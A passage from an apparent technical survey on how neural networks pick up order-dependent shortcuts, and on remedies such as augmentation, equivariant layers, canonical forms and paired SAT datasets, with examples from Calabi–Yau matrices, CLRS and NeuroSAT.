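An answer can be readable from a network's internal representations even if the network doesn't use it. Biloš and colleagues disabled one block of a tabular model, which lowered its final accuracy by 28 points. A simple classifier that they trained on the damaged representations still predicted the labels with 75.2% accuracy, compared with 81.2% before the damage. Most of the information had survived, but in a form that the rest of the model could not use. To show that a network uses information, investigators have to interfere with that information and check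 whether the output changes accordingly.

### Blind spots

Some cues survive shuffling, such as the number of rows in a matrix, or an entry of 50 or more in the lists whose generator always drew the largest number from that range. A network that relies on such a cue can score equally well in all three arms and have a flip rate of zero. Someone who suspects a particular cue can find it with cue-only baselines, and a test set from a second generator may expose a cue that nobody suspected.

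Investigators can shuffle inputs only in ways they know to be harmless, so shuffling tests miss other equivalences, such as the one between a two-row and a three-row matrix for the same Calabi–Yau space. Investigators may also assume a symmetry that does not exist. Swapping x and y leaves x + y unchanged but usually changes x − y, so a network is right to change its answer for x − y. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that tests based on altered inputs generally need an expert to choose the alterations, and that detection methods seldom state their assumptions.

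A test can also miss a shortcut if it uses too few training runs, shuffles or questions. Networks of the same design can learn different rules from different random starting weights. If one training run in five ends in a shortcut, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of five runs will. If a network changes its answer on 1% of the rewritings of an object, ten random shuffles have less than a 10% chance of including one of them. Qiao and colleagues measured a drop of 0.17 points on 192 questions, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 3.3.

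Finally, a network may fail on shuffled inputs only because they are unfamiliar. In the ascending lists, the integers 9 and 10 never appear in the first position, so a network with separate weights for each position is never trained on them there. Of the 720 ordered lists, 356 put at least one integer in a position where it never occurs in an ascending list. Errors on these lists could come from untrained weights rather than from the last-entry rule.

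An investigator can set these lists aside. Of the other 364, 244 are not ascending, and the last-entry rule is right on only 77 of those 244 (32%). A network whose only difficulty is integers in new positions should do well on all 244. These 244 lists are still unfamiliar in one respect, because each has a larger number before a smaller one.

The errors provide better evidence. The last-entry rule predicts a specific answer for every list, such as 5 for (8, 3, 5). If a network's wrong answers consistently match the last entry, unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation for them.

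## Which remedies restore invariance, and what do they cost?

Researchers can change a network's training data, layers or input format to make it give the same answer however an object is written. Only some of these changes guarantee invariance, and those that do can reduce accuracy, increase computing time or discard information that the task needs.

### Training on rewritten copies

Augmentation adds rewritten copies of the training examples with the target unchanged. If the builders of the three-integer dataset add all six orders of every list, the last-entry rule is right on only a third of the training examples, so training no longer favours it.

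Augmentation works best when orbits are small. Aslan and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, giving four versions of each image. A small neural network recognised 94.1% of the digits without augmentation, 94.8% with half as many added images as originals, and 96.1% when trained on all four versions of every image. A linear classifier scored about 63% with either amount of augmentation, probably because it has too few weights to use the extra examples.

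Matrices have much larger orbits. A 12 by 15 array has about 6 × 10²⁰ row and column permutations, but many of them make no difference to a small padded matrix because exchanging two rows of zeros changes nothing. The Calabi–Yau matrix with rows (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3) therefore has only 138,600 distinct arrangements. A matrix with 8 rows and 10 columns can have about 2 × 10¹⁷, so a thousand permuted copies of it would cover only one arrangement in 200 trillion.

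Training on a sample of arrangements encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows theoretically that, under certain conditions on the architecture, gradient descent on augmented data keeps a symmetric network symmetric. Adding regularization, an extra penalty during training, also draws nearby networks towards symmetry.

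### Averaging over orders

A model becomes exactly invariant if it averages its outputs over every order of the input. Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018), in *Janossy Pooling*, write this as

F(x) = (1/n!) × (sum of f(π·x) over all n! permutations π)

where f can be any network that reads a list of n elements in order.

A model can be invariant to input order and still give wrong answers. Suppose it has learned to return the last entry of a list instead of the maximum. Averaging its outputs over the six orders of 2, 5 and 9 gives 16/3 whatever the input order, although the maximum is 9. The averaging therefore has to be in place during training, so that the loss penalises such answers.

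For a list of ten numbers, F requires 3,628,800 evaluations of f. Letting f read only a few elements at a time reduces this number, since ten numbers form 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples. Another way to reduce it is to pick one random order for each example at every training step, which amounts to augmentation with fresh copies.

Training on random orders minimises the average loss of the separate predictions, not the loss of their average. If the target is 19 and the network predicts 18 for one order and 20 for another, each prediction has a squared error of 1, but their average has an error of 0. Murphy and colleagues point out that a network trained this way for a finite time still depends on order, so they also average its predictions over several random orders at test time. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) similarly notes that test-time augmentation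 in general improves predictions but does not guarantee symmetry.

### Layers that treat every position alike

Researchers can also build the symmetry into the network. Suppose a linear layer turns a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers, and L_ij is the weight from input j to output i. The layer is equivariant if rearranging its inputs rearranges its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. For every permutation π, this requires

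L_π(i)π(j) = L_ij for all i and j.

Some permutation takes any position to any other, so all the diagonal weights L_ii must be equal. Some permutation also takes any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so all the off-diagonal weights must be equal. If each off-diagonal weight is b and each diagonal weight is a + b, then

L = aI + b11ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the matrix whose entries are all 1. Output i is therefore a times input i, plus b times the sum of all the inputs.

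Suppose a layer multiplies each number in a list by a and adds b times the list's sum. With a = 3 and b = −1, the list (2, 5, 9) becomes (−10, −1, 11), and (9, 2, 5) becomes (11, −10, −1), so reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. A network can stack several such layers, with the same activation function at every position, and then add up the outputs or take the largest. The result is exactly invariant for all n! orders of n inputs, without extra training data.

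This leaves the layer with 2 adjustable weights instead of n². If rows and columns can move independently, as in the Calabi–Yau matrices, a layer has four weights, one each for pairs of entries that are the same entry, share only a row, share only a column, or share neither. Using many parallel copies of each layer, called channels, recovers some flexibility. The invariant MLP that Aslan and colleagues trained had six such layers with 100 channels each. Its accuracy varied so much with large batches that they trained it on one example at a time.

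The restriction may also reduce accuracy, as the scores on the original Calabi–Yau matrices and on polytopes suggested, but the networks in those comparisons differ in other ways.

Murphy and colleagues give cleaner evidence about one common design, which processes each element separately, adds up the results and passes the sum to a final network. Their tasks included finding the range (largest minus smallest) of five integers from 0 to 99 and the variance of ten. The table gives the root mean squared error. For comparison, a typical variance in the second task is about 750.

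| Elements processed together | Final step | Range: correct | Variance: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 4% | 119.05 |
| 2 | Linear | 9% | 4.37 |
| 3 | Linear | 21% | 8.99 |
| 1 | MLP | 97% | 1.95 |
| Whole list, in random orders | MLP | 100% | 0.40 |

A model that processes elements one at a time and ends with a linear step can only add up separate contributions, but the range depends on how the elements compare. The variance is half the average squared difference between pairs, which explains why processing pairs reduced the error so much. A flexible final network can make up for most of what the sum loses, but it has to separate the elements that the sum combined. The recurrent network in the last row, which read the whole list, was the most accurate but only approximately invariant.

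### Sorting the input first

Converting all versions of an object to one canonical form makes any model exactly invariant, because the model receives the same input for each version. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) contrasts canonicalization with augmentation, which spreads the training signal over many versions of each example.

Aslan and colleagues extended ascending order from lists to matrices with what they call the ascending projection. Its simplest version sorts the columns so that the first row is in ascending order, then sorts the rows so that the first column is too.

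This works perfectly for the multiplication tables of groups. Suppose a group has elements e₁, …, eₙ, with e₁ as the identity, and a permuted table has the row of some element g at the top. Sorting the columns by their top entries puts the column of g⁻¹eⱼ in position j. The first column is now that of g⁻¹, so sorting the rows by their first entries puts the row of eᵢg in position i. The entry in row i and column j is then eᵢg·g⁻¹eⱼ = eᵢeⱼ, which does not depend on g. Sorting therefore turns every permuted table of the group into the same standard table.

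After this step, a linear classifier sorted the tables of the five eight-element groups into two classes with 99.4% accuracy, while an MLP without the step performed at chance. The remaining 0.6% error is odd, because the step should leave only one distinct table per group. Each of these tables accounts for at least a sixth of the data, so misclassifying one would lower accuracy by far more than 0.6 points. Perhaps the program did not reduce every table completely.

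### Why ties break sorting

Sorting rows and columns can fail to give equivalent matrices the same form when entries repeat. No row of a multiplication table contains the same element twice, but many Calabi–Yau matrices consist mostly of zeros. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1), (0, 2) and the matrix with rows (1, 1), (2, 0) differ only by a column swap. Sorting the columns by the first row changes neither matrix, because the entries in that row are equal. Sorting the rows by the first column then turns the first matrix into (0, 2), (1, 1) but leaves the second unchanged, so the two still differ.

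Aslan and colleagues' full rule first moves the smallest entry to the top left corner, which resolves this example because both matrices become (0, 2), (1, 1). But the rule still fails for the matrices with rows (0, 0), (1, 2) and with rows (0, 0), (2, 1), which differ only in column order. In both, the smallest entry is already in the corner, the two entries in the first row are equal, and the rows are in order, so the rule changes neither matrix.

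Their alternative, the Dirichlet projection, uses all the entries at once. For each arrangement of the input, it multiplies every entry by the entry in the same position of a fixed reference array, whose entries are all different, and adds up the products. The canonical form is the arrangement with the smallest total. For lists, this is the same as sorting. With the reference list (3, 2, 1), the numbers 2, 5 and 9 give the smallest total in the order 2, 5, 9, where it is 2·3 + 5·2 + 9·1 = 25.

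For the pair of matrices on which the ascending rule failed, we can use a reference with rows (4, 3) and (2, 1). The arrangement (0, 0), (1, 2) has a total of 4, and (0, 0), (2, 1) has a total of 5. Moving the zeros to the bottom row gives 10 or 11. Both matrices therefore become (0, 0), (1, 2), which has the lowest total.

A computer cannot compare 6 × 10²⁰ totals, so Aslan and colleagues search for the smallest one step by step. At each step, they try all 25 swaps of neighbouring rows or neighbouring columns and keep the best, stopping when no swap lowers the total. Because the search can stop before reaching the smallest total, they repeat it from 155 starting arrangements, which takes 155 times as much computation but clearly improved accuracy. The exact projection would remove the dependence on order, apart from any remaining ties, but the approximate one can still give two orderings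 of the same matrix different forms.

The table shows the results of training the Inception network on Calabi–Yau matrices put into each form. As before, the networks in the right-hand column learned from permuted matrices.

| Canonical form | Original matrices | Permuted matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending | 96.9% ± 0.9 | 53.9% ± 2.0 |
| Dirichlet | 97.5% ± 0.7 | 96.3% ± 1.6 |

The Dirichlet projection raised the Inception network's score on permuted matrices by 12 points, from 84.4%, and made its results much more consistent between runs. It added only 0.5 points on the original matrices, as one would expect if the catalogue already has a fairly consistent order.

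The ascending projection did worse than both no canonical form and the 62% from counting rows. Aslan and colleagues suggest that ties are the reason. Ties explain why sorting failed to help, but not why it made results worse, since a badly sorted matrix is still an arrangement of the same matrix. Aslan and colleagues also define a descending version, which prioritizes non-zero entries and might suit these matrices better, but they did not include it in this comparison.

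A canonical order can also be consistent but unhelpful. Murphy and colleagues give the example of sorting pairs of numbers by the first coordinate when the answer depends on the order of the second. They also cite a study of networks of linked items in which a canonical order based on importance gave lower accuracy than random orders.

Alur and colleagues proved that a simplified decoder-only transformer cannot sort its own input, and they found that a trained one did no better than guessing. Accuracy became nearly perfect when they let every token attend to every other token. It is therefore safer to sort the input before a decoder-only model reads it.

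### Which remedy works best?

Invariant models have stronger theoretical guarantees than models that use canonical forms, which have stronger guarantees than ordinary models. In *When and How to Canonize*, Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) bounded the difference between a model's training loss and its expected loss on new data from the same source. The bounds depend on the covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover all the inputs the model might receive. If this number doubles, the same guarantee requires about twice as many training examples.

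An invariant model needs to handle only one point per orbit, which gives the smallest covering number. A canonical form can match that number or do as badly as a model with no symmetry at all. For lists of numbers, Sverdlov and colleagues prove that sorting is optimal, because two lists that are close in some order are also close once sorted.

Sorting points in the plane by their first coordinate can turn a tiny change in the input into a large one. The points (0.50, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.9) are in order, but moving the first to (0.52, 0.1) swaps them, so the sequence of second coordinates changes from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). For 20 points in a square, covering the sorted arrangements takes at least 2,097,152 balls of radius 1/4, while covering the orbits, which ignore the order of the points, takes at most 1,771. Sorting along a Hilbert curve, a winding path that keeps most neighbours close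 together, avoids exponential growth in the number of balls as points are added.

These are worst-case limits and may be far from what happens in practice. Sverdlov and colleagues found that averaging over the whole group did better than canonical forms in several experiments, but averaging is infeasible for large groups. They also prove that the covering numbers differ by at most a factor of the group's size, so the choice matters less when the group is small.

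On permuted Calabi–Yau matrices, the Inception network with the Dirichlet projection scored 96.3% and the invariant MLP scored 91.4%, the reverse of the predicted order. This does not contradict the theory, which compares models that are otherwise equally smooth and does not cover how well each fits the training data. Inception was the better network for this task, and a canonical form let Aslan and colleagues keep using it.

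*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compared built-in symmetry with data augmentation on a dataset of small molecules, using the same architecture and settings for both. Errors fell faster with more data when the symmetry was built in than when the model learned it from augmentation. With little data, however, augmentation was sometimes more accurate, which is surprising because people usually recommend built-in symmetry for small datasets.

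Other comparisons are also mixed. According to *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025), Quiroga and colleagues (2020) found no advantage for equivariant networks in image classification. Gerken and colleagues (2022) found a large advantage for labeling the parts of images on a sphere, and larger models and datasets did not close the gap. All these comparisons concern molecules or images, where the symmetries are mostly rotations, so they are only indirect evidence about permuting the rows of a matrix.

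### When order is part of the problem

The order of the inputs sometimes determines the answer. Depth-first search explores a graph by moving to an unvisited neighbour until it gets stuck, then going back. If several neighbours are available, it usually takes the lowest-numbered one. When nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all connected to each other, the search goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3. Swapping the labels 2 and 3 reverses the last step, so a network that ignored the numbering could not determine which of those two nodes to visit first.

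Depth-first search is one of 30 textbook algorithms in CLRS, a benchmark that tests whether networks can learn algorithms from examples. Training graphs usually have 16 nodes and test graphs 64. Each node has a position index, (i − 1)/n for node i of n, so consecutive indices differ by 1/16 in training and by 1/64 in testing. This spacing is an artefact of graph size, although the order of the indices is real information.

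*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) showed that the spacing of node indices matters. The network performed depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs. It failed on the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, which form the same kind of graph, because their indices ran from 0 to 0.25 instead of from 0 to 1.

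As a remedy, they drew random numbers between 0 and 1 during training, sorted them, and used them as the indices. This preserves the order of the nodes but makes the spacing useless as a cue. The table compares scores on the larger test graphs for the tasks that depend on order, except two whose scores were already close to 100.

| Task | Even spacing | Random spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the subarray with the largest sum | 26.6 | 47.9 |
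| Best order for multiplying matrices | 80.7 | 92.1 |
| Depth-first search | 25.4 | 31.7 |
| Topological sort | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| String matching | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Mean, including the two omitted tasks | 60.5 | 66.2 |

The mean score over all 24 distinct tasks rose from 69.2 to 71.1. Training converged more slowly with random indices, so Mahdavi and colleagues used them for only about half of the graphs in each batch. Scores for depth-first search and string matching remained low, which shows that spacing was only part of the problem.

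Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, removed the position indices from every task whose output does not depend on them. In sorting, for example, each number has to point to the next smaller one, so positions would matter only for breaking ties between equal numbers, which do not occur in the benchmark. They kept the indices for depth-first search, topological sort and finding strongly connected components, which involves depth-first search.

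The sorting score rose to 90.7, compared with 68.5 to 81.3 for the standard network trained without intermediate steps. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also changed the architecture, so the gain does not come from removing positions alone.

Training on pairs of equivalent inputs then raised the score to 98.7. The lists (2, 9, 5) and (10, 40, 31) have the same relative order, so any sorting method based on comparisons goes through the same steps for both. An extra term in the loss rewarded the network for representing corresponding numbers similarly at every step. The method requires knowing which inputs are equivalent, and it hardly changed the results for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges that connect a graph with the smallest total weight.

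### Formulas without symbol names

Order matters in only some parts of a logical formula. A theorem prover usually works with a set of clauses, each of which states that at least one of several conditions, called literals, holds. Reordering the clauses, or the literals within them, does not change the meaning, and neither does renaming symbols consistently. But swapping the two sides of an inequality does, since x < y and y < x mean different things.

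In *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning*, Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban (2019) built a network that processes a set of clauses as a graph, with nodes for clauses, symbols and the terms built from them. The network uses names only to decide which occurrences belong to the same node, so consistent renaming doesn't change its output, and neither does reordering clauses or literals. The design also handles replacing a condition with its negation throughout a problem.

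Ignoring names is useful because converting a theorem into clauses creates many new symbols. These made up almost 40% of the symbols in one dataset, and a network that learns each symbol by name would have learned nothing about them.

The network guided a simple theorem prover called leanCoP. After one round of training, leanCoP proved 1,322 test problems, compared with 908 when it was guided by decision trees with hand-designed features and had the same search limits. Without guidance, it proved 510. The two guided systems differ in more than invariance, so invariance may not account for all of the improvement.

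The graph loses some information about the order of arguments. It records only which arguments are next to each other, so f(t₁, t₂, t₁) and f(t₂, t₁, t₂) have the same encoding, because both contain the adjacent pairs (t₁, t₂) and (t₂, t₁). Olšák and colleagues consider this loss acceptable. Names can also carry information, but in a separate test the network guessed 65% of the original symbol names correctly from the structure. Its mistakes included confusing union with intersection, which obey very similar laws.

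### Nearly identical problems with opposite answers

None of these methods removes cues that stay the same when the input is reordered, such as the number of rules in a logic puzzle. To remove those, researchers have to change which problems the dataset contains. Balancing one feature at a time leaves other cues in place, as it did in the SimpleLogic puzzles. Pairing each problem with an almost identical one that has the opposite answer balances many features at once.

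Selsam, Lamm and colleagues trained a network called NeuroSAT on such pairs in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018). The network predicts whether a set of clauses is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. They warn that crude statistics can be enough to predict the answer perfectly if the dataset is carelessly built.

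They generated each pair in four steps:

1. Add random clauses one at a time.
2. After each addition, use a conventional solver to check whether the set is still satisfiable.
3. Stop at the first clause that makes it unsatisfiable.
4. Copy the set and negate one literal in that last clause.

The copy is always satisfiable. Before the last clause was added, some assignment made all the other clauses true. That assignment must make every literal in the last clause false, or the full set would still be satisfiable. Negating any one of those literals therefore makes the last clause true under the same assignment.

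For example, the clauses "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y" are all true only if x and y are both true. Adding "not x or not y" makes the set unsatisfiable. Changing this last clause to "x or not y" makes the set satisfiable again.

Both problems in a pair have the same number of clauses, the same clause lengths and the same variables in the same places, so none of these features can predict the answer. Nobody has to list the features in advance.

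A small edit can still introduce a cue to the answer, like the parity cue in the original Schubert polynomial dataset. Negating a literal also changes whether the number of negations is odd or even, but this doesn't reveal the answer, because the generator negates literals at random, so odd and even counts are about equally common with either answer.

NeuroSAT also gives the same output when clauses or literals are reordered, variables are renamed, or a variable is exchanged with its negation. After training on millions of problems with 10 to 40 variables, it correctly classified 85% of new 40-variable problems, with 96% accuracy on unsatisfiable problems and 73% on satisfiable ones.

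Selsam and colleagues trained their network only to predict whether a problem was satisfiable, but they could extract a satisfying assignment from its internal representations for 70% of the satisfiable problems. This is the best evidence that the network learned more than a shortcut. It could also solve larger problems when run for more steps, and problems that encode other tasks, such as graph colouring.

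Removing the easy cues made the task much harder to learn. An LSTM, a recurrent network without these invariances, could not get more than 50% of examples right, even on its training set. The method also needs a conventional solver to check each new clause, which limits the size of the training problems.

Selsam and colleagues also trained the same architecture on a different dataset, in which every unsatisfiable problem contained a small contradiction. The network learned to detect those contradictions instead of searching for assignments. They wanted this behaviour because it can help to construct proofs, but it also shows that the rule a network learns still depends on its training data, even when the network is invariant to order and names.

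Pairs are useful for testing too. One CLRS task is to find the bridges of a graph, which are the edges whose removal would disconnect part of it. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a network that scored over 98 on this task, but nearly all the bridges in the test graphs were in chains branching off a larger component. They therefore generated 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two well-connected halves. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the halves and was a bridge. In the other, a second edge joined them, so the first was no longer a bridge.

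The network classified that edge correctly in both graphs for only 7 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with 250 expected from random guessing. This suggests that it nearly always gave the same answer for both graphs, as it would if it recognised bridges by their position in a chain.
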